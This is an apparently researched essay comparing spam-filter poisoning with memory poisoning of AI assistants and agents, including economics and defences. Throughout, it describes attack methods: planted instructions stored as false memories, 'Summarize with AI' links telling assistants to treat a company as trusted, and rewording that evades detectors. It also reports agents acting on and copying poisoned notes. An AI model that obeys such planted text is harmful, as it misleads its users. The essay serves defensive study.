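| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 92% / 96% | 54% / 79% | 58% / 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 91% / 94% | 69% / 60% | 52% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | 90% / 95% | 83% / 89% | 74% / 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 91% / 95% | 78% / 82% | 69% / 66% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 95% / 95% | 85% / 80% | – |

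The last column comes from a separate calculation that followed the same examples through every stage, so it doesn't exactly equal the product of the others. Pulipaka and colleagues give no such figure for DeepSeek. (Their discussion also puts its write rate for conversation goals at 82%, which contradicts the 96.2% in their results.)

The models failed at different stages. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false preference but acted on fewer than half of those it retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored an instruction about actions, and often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request. But when the researchers placed such instructions in its memory, it followed them in 60% of related tasks, so its protection against this attack came almost entirely from refusing to store them.

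Write rates also depended heavily on the attack text. With a simpler text from earlier work, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of the false conversation memories. The optimised text also worked on commercial websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 trials. The researchers chose those trials from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that the attack works on real products but don't measure how often it succeeds.

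For unrelated requests, the success rate over all three stages was at most 1% for conversation goals and 5% for action goals. These figures depend on how the assistant searches its memory. The researchers also tried a similarity search over stores of 40 to 60 memories. For unrelated conversations, it returned the false memory 34% to 44% of the time when it retrieved 15 memories (*k* = 15), but only 3% to 6% of the time when it retrieved five. Fifteen is roughly a third of such a store, so random selection would produce most of the 34% to 44%. In a store of thousands, the same search would probably return any given irrelevant memory far less often.

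False memories about actions were harder to displace. The similarity search returned them for 98% to 99% of unrelated agent tasks even with *k* = 5, perhaps because a note about handling files resembles almost any request to an agent that handles files. The main protection was that the agents seldom acted on them, doing so in 6% to 17% of unrelated tasks when they could see every memory.

A fuller memory does little to stop poisoned entries from being written. GPT-5.5's write rate, averaged over several attacks and defences, was 28.5% without existing memories and 28.4% with them. Most other models' rates also changed little, although Gemini's doubled from 19% to 39% when a separate program managed its memory. MemoryDojo's write rates hardly changed after the 48 conversations either, so almost all the dilution happens after the entries are written.

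### When the agent makes the copies

A memory may end up with more poisoned notes than the attacker supplied. An agent that retrieves a poisoned note and acts on it may record what it did, which puts the instruction into a new note. It may also revise a harmless note to include the instruction.

MemoryDojo distinguishes the entries that first contained the poison from later copies. With plain text, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one later copy, depending on the memory system. With optimised text, the range was 37% to 63%. Most of these sessions also retrieved an original entry. Sessions that retrieved only copies made up 1% to 8% of the total with plain text and 1% to 18% with optimised text. MemoryDojo removes retrieved notes from the session record before the system writes new ones, so these copies came from the agent's own responses and actions.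 A system that saves everything the model sees might produce more copies.

Copies help the attacker by taking more of the top *k* places, and several notes that agree may also look like an established practice. In *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), about 240 hostile copies accumulated in a memory of 3,000 entries and took about 23 of the top 50 places, even on unrelated requests. They made up about 8% of the memory but 46% of what the model read. However, the agent had gone through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to the attacker's page, far more exposure than the single observation in MemoryDojo. Storing summaries instead of raw history also reduced the attack's success rate from about 77% to 15% or less.

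Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how agents tend to follow the past records they retrieve, so an error in one record can carry over into later tasks and their records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a faulty rule leaves behind the records of tasks done under it, and the agent may derive the rule again from those records. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

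### When copies outnumber deletions

A simple model shows when copying can sustain an attack. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let $P_t$ be the number of poisoned notes after session *t*, *a* the average number of new copies per session, and *δ* the fraction of notes that the system deletes in each session. Then

$$P_{t+1} = P_t + a - \delta P_t$$

The number of poisoned notes grows as long as new copies per session, $a$, exceed deletions, $\delta P_t$. The value of $a$ is the chance that a session retrieves any poison, multiplied by the average number of copies that follow. If 60% of sessions retrieve poison and one in five of those produces a copy, $a$ is 0.12. With 1% of notes deleted per session, a single poisoned note becomes about eight after 100 sessions and levels off at 12. If only 4% of sessions retrieve poison, $a$ is 0.008, which is less than the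 expected deletions of 0.01, and the poison tends to die out. Adding legitimate notes on the subject can therefore both hide the poison for one request and reduce the number of new copies.

Wu and colleagues use a related condition for their program libraries. They estimate how many new hostile programs each existing one produces per round:

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

Here *q* is how often the agent retrieves the program in a round, *c* is the chance that it copies the hostile code after retrieval, and *φ* is the fraction of new programs that survive in the library. The infection can sustain itself only if *ρ* is greater than 1. If the agent copies the code 60% of the time and half of the new programs survive, the infection persists only if the agent retrieves each hostile program more than 3.3 times per round. This fits the finding by Dash and colleagues that agents designed to write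 and retrieve more aggressively are easier to exploit.

To test whether an infection could continue without the attacker, Wu and colleagues removed the planted programs after the first round. In each later round, they replaced half of the library with programs the agent had just written. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of tasks on which the agent copied hostile code reached 68% by the fifth round. The share rose slightly to 29% with Gemma 4, held steady with Devstral, declined slowly with GPT-OSS, and dropped back immediately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax.

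DeepSeek copied hostile code more readily than Gemma, but its programs were so specific to their original tasks that later searches stopped returning them. Gemma's programs were general enough to keep matching new tasks. The formula had predicted that DeepSeek's infection would sustain itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's copies competed with one another for the same few requests, which the formula doesn't account for.

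Replacing old entries doesn't necessarily remove poison. In the detector that forgot old data, the attacker's influence faded because legitimate traffic replaced the attacker's data. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the replacements came from an agent that was already copying hostile code. With the planted programs left in place, replacing a quarter of the library per round kept DeepSeek's infection rate near its starting level. When they replaced half, the rate levelled off at about 53% of tasks. When they replaced three quarters, it had reached 60% and was still rising.

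This setup favours growth because the agent had to write a program for every task, and its output quickly filled the library. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences, copying usually didn't keep up with dilution, and the share of tasks affected fell with distance from the poisoned session in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, the share stayed at around 15% because core memory kept the attack in the model's context without new copies.

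Copying undermines results on attacker effort that assume the attacker's share of the data is fixed. Kloft and Laskov's cap, for example, relies on everyone else's data pulling the detector back, but an agent's own new notes can add to the poison. If the agent writes one legitimate note per session in the illustration above, about 11% of its new notes will be poisoned, although the attacker has supplied nothing since the first session. The relevant share is therefore the poisoned fraction of everything that enters the memory, including the agent's own notes, and the attacker has to supply only the initial poisoned entries.

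The attacker doesn't have to do anything to maintain the poison if its copies survive, but has to plant it again if they die out. Getting a second note stored should take about as much effort as the first, because write rates barely depend on how full the memory is. The second note will usually have less effect, though, because it competes with everything the agent has stored in the meantime.

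## Who has done this outside the laboratory, and did it pay?

Laboratory attackers poisoned spam filters by sending carefully chosen mail, but real spammers have more simply given the filter false corrections. Large email providers let users correct the filter's mistakes, and anyone can open an account. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's experience with abuse, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

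Nelson had thought mislabelling attacks were less plausible than others because mislabelling relied on users' mistakes, but the spammers on Gmail controlled the accounts that did the labelling.

The clearest field evidence on agents involves ordinary companies that poisoned agents' memory to advertise. For both spam filters and agents, we know much more about what the attackers did than about what they earned.

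### Voting for one's own spam

Spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" on their own messages at least six years before the Gmail campaigns. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) found the practice in four months of user votes at a large webmail provider. Its detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts that were probably taking part, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

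These votes carry weight because honest users cast so few of them. Taylor and colleagues explain that Gmail keeps statistics on how much spam and legitimate mail comes from each source, such as an IP address or domain, and sends mail from the worst sources straight to the spam folder. The statistics come partly from automatic classification and partly from clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. But many users hardly ever look in their spam folder, and users click the buttons only to correct errors, so nobody reports a message that is already in the spam folder.

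Suppose a campaign lands in a million spam folders and 20 honest users mark it "not spam" by mistake. If the attacker owns 10,000 of those accounts, or 1%, and votes once from each, the attacker casts 99.8% of the votes on that campaign. The automatic verdicts still count against the sender, so success isn't guaranteed.

Voting also avoids the free-rider problem that Stern and colleagues saw in mass poisoning, where one spammer does the work and every spammer benefits. According to Ramachandran and colleagues, the votes let the spammer's own IP addresses keep sending longer, which does little to help competitors.

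It is harder to establish whether the votes made money. Ramachandran and colleagues write that the votes caused spam to pass as legitimate mail, so the attack had some effect at that provider. Bursztein gives no figures for what the four attempts on Gmail cost or earned, and doesn't say whether they shifted the filter. Spammers who keep trying presumably expect a return, but they may also keep using a method that rarely works if it costs almost nothing.

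Attackers also use feedback to get good content blocked or demoted, which is closer to the focused attack. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. These examples show that people will abuse feedback to harm a rival, but neither involves email, so they don't show that anyone has blocked a rival's bid by poisoning a spam filter.

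### What the accounts cost

Someone who wants to vote thousands of times needs thousands of accounts, which are sold on a market. Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) studied this market for ten months and bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts for their paper *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues gave a talk on this research, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, which listed bulk prices for ordinary accounts and put phone-verified ones at 10 to 100 times as much.

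The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) gives more recent prices, but only for the text-message verification needed to open an account, averaged over many platforms. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes one Chinese-language shop that sells ready-made Gmail accounts.

| What was for sale | Period | Price per thousand |
|---|---|---|
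| Mail.ru accounts | 2014 | $5 |
| Yahoo accounts | 2014 | $8 |
| Text-message verification, UK | 2024–25 | $100 |
| Text-message verification, US | 2024–25 | $260 |
| Text-message verification, Japan | 2024–25 | $4,930 |
| Gmail accounts at one shop | Undated | From about $1,370 |

At the 2014 price for Yahoo accounts, 1.1 million accounts would have cost about $8,800. With phone verification, they would have cost between $88,000 and $880,000. Sellers can reduce that cost with free internet phone services, which Iatskiv and colleagues found they used heavily.

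List prices can also understate the cost. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. A buyer who pays for failed attempts would spend almost five times the list price per verified account with the first supplier.

However, the voters at the webmail provider may not have bought their accounts. Ramachandran and colleagues describe the accounts as compromised, meaning spammers had taken them over from real users, and say spammers also sent spam from such accounts. A spammer who already has accounts for sending mail can vote with them at almost no extra cost.

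### What spam earned

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised had worldwide revenue of about $200 million a year, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about a hundred times as much. Barreno and colleagues' simplifying assumption that the defender's loss equals the attacker's gain therefore fails for ordinary spam, and estimates of the damage are a poor guide to whether an attack pays.

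The revenue estimate is based on work by computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations. In 2008, one group infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and redirected the links in some of its pharmacy advertisements to a harmless copy of the shop. Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages led 28 people to try to buy something. Their orders would have totaled $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. Graham's ceiling of 15 responses per million was almost 200 times the response rate in this campaign.

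Hiring someone to send the messages would have cost about $80 per million, ten times the revenue the messages brought in. Storm's operators could probably profit only because they used computers they had already hijacked. Twenty-eight purchases from one campaign is a small sample, and other products may have sold better. But margins seem to have been thin enough that small changes in cost mattered.

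At these prices, the poisoning attack that Graham-Cumming tested could not have made a profit. Sending his 341,700 junk messages would have cost about $27, or 27 cents for each of the 101 spam messages that got through. Storm earned less than one cent per delivered message, even if only one in a thousand of its messages reached an inbox.

### Why disguise was usually cheaper

A spammer who only wants an advertisement delivered can change the advertisement instead of the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek calculated how few innocent words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam delivered. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. The naive Bayes filter scores each word separately, while the maximum entropy filter sets all the word weights together. The table shows the result for the best word list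 of each type.

| Words added | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Made the message look more like spam | Made the message look more like spam |
| Most common words in ordinary text | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Words found by sending test messages to the filter | 30 or fewer | 30 or fewer |

The word list that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other. A spammer who didn't know which filter the victim used would have needed about 256 words to be safe against both, still very little text.

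By this measure, a spammer could get about 100 messages delivered by sending 200 with 150 extra words in each. Graham-Cumming needed more than 300,000 extra messages for the same result. The two experiments used different filters and different mail, and Lowd and Meek allowed their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, far more than Graham-Cumming's did, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

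Spammers also have to do the work of testing which messages arrive. In an earlier experiment, Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages to a single user to find a small set of words that worked, and each message contained a remote image that revealed whether it had been delivered. Without that feedback, only 0.04% of his messages with random words got through. A spammer targeting a webmail service can open an account there and see what arrives. Lowd and Meek proved in *Adversarial Learning* that, for filters that add up word weights, a manageable number of tests is enough to find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

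Specialists can spread the cost of testing over many customers. Bursztein describes underground services that check malicious files against all the antivirus programs, or disguise the files and offer a warranty. A poisoner can't divide the work so easily, because the poison has to reach the particular filter the victim uses.

Spammers who disguise their messages with added words also have to keep finding new words, because Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining was effective against this tactic. But these spammers see the result immediately, while a poisoner has to wait for the filter to retrain.

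Poisoning a spam filter can make it block a rival's bid, which rewording a message can't do. Rewording also does little for a sender whose address already has a bad reputation. "Not spam" votes can improve that reputation, which may explain why spammers were still using them in 2018, long after cheap ways of disguising text were available.

### Companies that wrote to their readers' assistants

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were planting recommendations for themselves in the memories of AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts written to do this. The prompts came from 31 companies, one of which sold security products. The companies spanned 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

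The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. It asks for the summary the reader expects, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. The most aggressive versions included whole passages of marketing copy.

Unlike the attacker that Dash and colleagues studied, a company with one of these buttons can pose as the user, because the assistant receives the prompt as the user's own message. A warning to distrust text from outside sources therefore gives little protection. But the company needs each user to click the button, whereas an instruction hidden in a document needs only an agent that processes the document.

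The companies needed no technical skill. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a ready-made code package and website plugins, advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Attackers rarely use their real names, but these companies had to in order to be recommended.

Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many memories changed or whether any assistant then recommended a company more often. Its researchers used a fictional website to show that a click could make an assistant save the site as a trusted source. They also found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in Microsoft's Copilot. Their example of a finance chief who signs a multimillion-dollar contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

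Fifty prompts is also hard to interpret without knowing how many links the researchers reviewed. The true number may be much higher, since the researchers searched links in email and most such buttons are probably on websites. Microsoft's figures show that dozens of companies have tried the practice, which is not enough to establish its conclusion that the practice is already widespread.

The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, says that harm has occurred. But the evidence it gives, that Microsoft tracked attempts and identified the organisations behind them, doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The AI-generated entry also says more than 50 companies were involved, apparently mistaking the number of prompts for the number of companies.

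Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four attacks on AI agents, all by research teams and published within about ten days in July. One targeted memory, and in another, a security firm showed that a browser extension could forge a user's click and get Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to read private email. Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but researchers don't need to find victims, avoid arrest or turn the result into money. In November, O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reported further warnings from security specialists, one of whom pointed out that an agent may act on a planted fact weeks later. That delay would make real cases hard to recognise, because the victim may not connect a bad decision with a page the agent read the month before.

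### When would it pay?

Without revenue figures, the best we can do is work out what would have to be true for an attack to make money. Let *N* be the number of people the attacker reaches, *V* the value of one success, *c* the cost per person reached and *F* the fixed cost. If each attempt has to pass several steps, and $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are the chances of passing each step after passing the one before, the expected profit is

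$$\Pi = N\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k\,V - c) - F$$

The attacker breaks even when a success is worth

$$V^* = \frac{c + F/N}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k}$$

The table covers two cases, a company with a promotional button and a criminal who emails false payment details to people whose agents read their mail. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| | Promotional button | False payment details |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 20,000 | 1,000 |
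| Reader clicks, or agent reads the email | 2% | 50% |
| Written to memory, if clicked or read | 40% | 20% |
| Retrieved later, if written | 25% | 40% |
| Acted on, if retrieved | 50% | 15% |
| Expected successes | 20 | 6 |
| Value per success | $30 | $500 |
| Fixed cost | $100 | $2,000 |
| Cost per person reached | $0 | $0.10 |
| Expected profit | $500 | $900 |
| Break-even value per success | $5 | $350 |

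The criminal earns more than the company but has a much smaller margin. A defence that stopped a third of the criminal's successes would leave four, worth $2,000, which wouldn't cover the $2,100 in costs. The company would lose money only if a defence stopped more than five in six of its successes, because it has spent so little. It already has a website with readers, just as the spammers already had accounts.

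The risk of getting caught could make the button unprofitable for the company. If there is a 2% chance that it is exposed and loses $50,000 in business, the expected loss is $1,000, twice the profit from the button. An anonymous spammer has no business reputation to lose. However, Bursztein warns that attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to hide their own activity or get those people penalised, so the company named in a planted note may not have planted it.

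The value of a success varies more than anything else in the formula. With everything else unchanged, the company would lose $40 if each recommendation were worth $3 and earn almost $60,000 if each were worth $3,000. Companies that sell expensive services therefore have the strongest reason to try, even if most assistants ignore the instruction.

### One filter or many memories

The formula treats each person as a separate target, which suits private memories but not Gmail. Gmail's users share sender reputations and classifiers, so a spammer who shifts them affects many people at once. The expected profit is then closer to

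$$\Pi = s\,M\,v - A\,a - F$$

where *s* is the chance that the attack shifts the filter, *M* is the number of extra messages that reach inboxes if it does, *v* is the income per message, *A* is the number of accounts and *a* is the price of each. The cost depends on how many votes it takes to shift the filter, and doesn't rise with the number of people who then receive the spam.

Suppose, hypothetically, that spam earns $400 per million messages that reach an inbox and that the attack takes 10,000 accounts. At $1.37 each, the accounts cost $13,700, so the spammer must get about 34 million extra messages into inboxes to break even. At the 2014 price of Yahoo accounts, they would cost $80, and 200,000 extra messages would be enough. Storm probably sent about 900 million pharmacy messages a day, so a spammer of that size might recover even the higher cost quickly, while a small one might never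 recover it.

An attack on a shared filter is also closer to all or nothing. If one attempt in four shifts the filter, the spammer with the expensive accounts gets nothing from the other three, so each success has to make up for them by putting about 137 million extra messages into inboxes. Attempts on private memories succeed or fail separately. In the hypothetical button example, the company would usually get between 11 and 29 successes, so its income would be fairly predictable.

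A single web page can reach every agent or reader that visits it, whereas emailing a thousand people takes a thousand messages. An attacker can therefore reach more private memories at no extra cost, but still has to succeed with each one separately.

This difference doesn't always separate filters from agents. SpamBayes can run as a personal filter, which an attacker has to poison separately for each user. An agent that serves a whole team may have one shared memory, like the ones Dong and colleagues attacked, so a single false record could mislead everyone on the team.

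Attacks are also easier to notice and repair in a shared system than in a private one. Google can see votes from all its users and correct one filter for everyone. A person with one odd note in their assistant's memory has nothing to compare it with, and Microsoft advises users to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Its researchers noticed the pattern only because they could see links sent to many different people. A company that runs assistants for millions of users could search their memories for the same planted text, but it would have to read notes that users may reasonably expect to be private.

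## Does filtering out suspicious entries still work?

A user can delete a planted note only after noticing it, and few people read their assistant's memory. An automatic filter could check every entry. Researchers first tried this on email, by measuring how each message would affect a spam filter before the filter trained on it.

### Testing the effect of each message

Nelson and colleagues called their test Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It measures how much worse a small filter performs after training on one extra message, *Q*. The test draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from mail the filter already has, half of it spam. It trains one copy of the filter on the 20 messages and a second copy on the same 20 plus *Q*, and both copies then classify the 50 validation messages. It does this five times with fresh samples and averages the results:

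$$\text{harm}(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[h_i(T_i) - h_i(T_i \cup \{Q\})\Big]$$

Here $T_i$ is the training sample in trial *i*, and $h_i$ is the number of ham messages in that trial's validation sample that the filter classifies correctly. If the harm is too high, the real filter never trains on *Q*. The small training sample magnifies the effect of *Q*, because *Q* is one of 21 messages.

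Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 dictionary attack messages, 15 from each of seven versions of the attack. Each validation sample contained about 25 ham messages. The least harmful dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by an average of 6.8, and the most harmful ordinary spam reduced it by 4.4. A cut-off anywhere between those numbers catches every attack message and flags no ordinary spam.

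The test included only 120 ordinary messages, so the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. That would matter little, since a false alarm only makes the filter skip one training example. A bigger worry is that an attacker could divide the dictionary among many messages, so that each does less harm and perhaps falls below the cut-off. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that attackers might adapt to defences, but they didn't test this.

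RONI could not tell focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused message raises the scores of words in one email that hasn't arrived yet, while the validation sample contains only old mail. Even if the sample included a near-copy of the target, the filter would correctly classify only one fewer ham message, well below the drop of 4.4 that ordinary spam can cause. A company expecting an important bid could test each message separately against last year's bids, but it would have to know in advance which mail someone might want to block. RONI therefore stops an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail, but not one who can guess the words of a single email.

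### Moving the thresholds

The second defence in the same paper lets the filter train on everything and adjusts the score thresholds for classifying a message as ham or spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam, so spam may still score higher than ham. New thresholds could then separate them.

To find these thresholds, the defence trains a filter on half of the mail and scores the other half. For each possible threshold *t*, it computes

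$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)}$$

where $N_{S,<}(t)$ is the number of spam messages scoring below *t* and $N_{H,>}(t)$ is the number of ham messages scoring above it. These are the messages on the wrong side of *t*, and *g* is the fraction of them that are spam. The defence sets the lower threshold where *g* is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95. A looser version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

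Under a dictionary attack, the filter then sent no ham to the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure too, even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the mail. Users would no longer lose legitimate mail, but they would have to sort through the spam themselves, which is close to what a spammer wants.

### When a filter can stop an online attacker

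RONI has no theory behind it that would tell a defender when it works. For simpler filters, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out conditions under which an attacker succeeds quickly and conditions under which no number of examples is enough. Their learner is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to reach a verdict. It learns by gradient descent, one example at a time:

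$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta\, y\, x}{1 + e^{\,y\,\theta_t \cdot x}}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of weights, *x* is the example's list of features, *y* is its label (+1 or −1) and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each example pushes the weights along *x* if its label is +1, and in the opposite direction if its label is −1. The attacker sends examples that push the weights from their current values towards the values the attacker wants. A filter can stop this only by rejecting every example that pushes in that direction.

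Suppose the filter has only one feature, which averages +3 in spam (*y* = +1) and −3 in ham (*y* = −1). The correct weight is positive, and the attacker wants to make it negative by sending examples labelled spam with negative values of the feature.

A filter that limits only the size of examples never stops this attacker. If it rejects every value above 0.5 or below −0.5, the attacker can still send −0.5 repeatedly, while the filter discards nearly all the genuine data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants, because each example closes a fraction of the remaining gap to the attacker's target. When the size limit is already small, halving it roughly doubles the number of examples the attacker needs.

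A second kind of filter rejects examples too far from the average of their class. With a permitted distance of 2, it accepts spam only between 1 and 5. Every accepted example then pushes the weight up, so the attacker can never make it negative. With a permitted distance of 4, the filter accepts spam down to −1 and the attack succeeds quickly. In general, the attack succeeds quickly if the accepted region includes zero, because the attacker can then send small examples pointing in any direction.

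The third filter, called Slab, checks only an example's position along the line between the two class averages, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. It accepts an example if

$$\big|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot(x - \mu_y)\big| \le \tau$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average of the example's own class and $\tau$ is the limit. With one feature, Slab works exactly like the distance filter. With hundreds of features, ordinary examples differ from their average in many harmless ways, so a distance filter needs a wide limit to keep them. Slab ignores those differences. In the experiments, it could keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples and still block attacks that tried to reverse the model.

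Slab and the distance filter both depend on class averages computed from clean starting data. If the attacker contributed to that data, the averages would shift and the filters would accept different examples, much as Kloft and Laskov's detector accepted new requests once its centre had moved. Keeping the averages fixed avoids this, but they would go out of date as spam changes. Updating them from new mail gives the attacker another chance to move them.

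Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also tested streams in which the attacker supplied 10% of the examples. The Slab filter did best on all four data sets, and the size filter did worst. Film reviews, the only text in the study, were the hardest data to protect. With a weak filter, an attacker could cause more errors on them than there were poisoned examples. The filters usually worked best when they accepted 70% or 90% of the clean examples, so a defender should expect to discard some good data.

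Two artificial cases suggest why text is hard to protect from poisoning. If every clean example contains everything the learner needs, an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. If there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains only one, the same attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Email is more like the second case, because each message contains only a few of the words the filter has to learn.

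These guarantees cover attackers who want to move the whole model toward a chosen target. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri leave attacks on a single item to future work. A focused attack message could look like typical spam along the line that Slab checks and still contain the few rare words the attack needs, so Slab would probably miss it, as RONI did.

### Detectors that read the text

Agents allow a different kind of filter, because a language model can read an incoming text and judge whether it is an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection detectors on their benchmark, MPBench. They tested all four as published, then tested three again after retraining or adapting them to memory poisoning. In the table, "explicit" attacks contain commands or conspicuous repetition, while "plausible" ones are false facts, invented records of past tasks or harmful steps in a procedure.

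| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Explicit attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 5% | 48% | 47% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61% | 9% | 73% | 43% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62% | 3% | 74% | 42% |

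PromptArmor did best overall, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brings no meaningful improvement. That seems too harsh for PIGuard, which caught more than twice as many plausible attacks after retraining, and for CommandSans, whose false alarms fell from 45% to 9%. But all three ended up catching 42% to 47% of plausible attacks, which supports Dash and colleagues' broader explanation that the wording of a convincing false fact gives a detector little to find.

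Even a 1% false alarm rate is a burden if attacks are rare. If an agent read 10,000 harmless texts and ten attacks, PromptArmor would flag about 100 of the harmless texts and seven of the attacks. About 94% of the alarms a person had to review would be false.

If a detector catches 43% of plausible facts, the attacker needs about 1.7 times as many attempts per success. Against Hermes, the more permissive of the two agents on MPBench, the number would rise from about four to about six, assuming that the detector catches successful and unsuccessful attempts equally often. Explicit commands would need more than six times as many attempts, so an attacker facing PromptArmor would do better to state false facts than to give commands.

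To measure how much an attacker gains by rewording, Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two versions, one with authoritative instructions and one with polite requests or false descriptions. PromptArmor, this time running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the authoritative versions and 6% of the polite or descriptive ones. DataFilter caught none of the attacks in either version. The polite versions still worked on the agents, so the attacker could avoid nearly all detection by changing the tone.

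Torres and colleagues' own defence screens notes by source and possible harm before storage, and doesn't depend on spotting commands. They also added a second check, in which a model reviews each retrieved note before the agent sees it. Together, the checks reduced the overall attack success rate to below 12% on the three larger models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary office tasks. But the attackers again didn't try to get around the defence, and PromptArmor's results show how much a small change of wording can matter.

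Some attacks look harmless until the agent uses the notes. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark of 1,227 cases called *MemPoison*, the same name as Wang and colleagues' attack. In some cases, the attacker plants one plainly false note. In others, the attacker spreads a false claim over several individually harmless notes, for instance by mentioning a new server in one and giving its address in another. A third group uses dormant notes, which matter only when a particular task comes up, such as a monthly report. The table shows how often ten models gave the attacker's answer.

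| Defence | One false note | Claim spread over several notes | Dormant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judges each note before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

All of these defences left accuracy on clean tasks at about 94%, so filtering helps. It helps least when the harm depends on information that isn't available when the filter checks an entry, such as a later note or request. RONI had the same limitation against focused attacks.

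### Comparing memories with one another

One way around this problem is to wait until the agent has a request and then compare the memories it retrieves. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that most of an agent's memories are unpoisoned and will lead to similar conclusions, so a poisoned one should stand out.

The system retrieves four memories. For each one, a model writes how it would reason from that memory to an answer, then reduces the reasoning to a chain of people, objects and actions. A second prompt combines the four chains into a consensus plan, and a third checks each chain against that plan. The agent ignores any memory whose chain conflicts with the plan and stores that chain as a "lesson". If a later plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider before acting.

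Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison on a hospital-records agent. Without a defence, the agent retrieved poisoned entries every time and the whole attack always succeeded. With A-MemGuard, the agent retrieved them about 2% of the time or less, but the whole attack still succeeded in 6% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and search method. The paper's headline reduction of more than 95% therefore applies only to retrieval. On general-knowledge questions, A-MemGuard reduced the whole attack's success rate from 28%–54% to 18%–43%. Against the MINJA attack, it reduced the success rate from about 67% to about 25%.

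The defence roughly doubled the text the models processed on the hospital tasks, from about 3,600 tokens to 7,800. The hospital agent's accuracy on ordinary questions changed little in two of the four setups, but fell by 10 and 12 percentage points in the other two.

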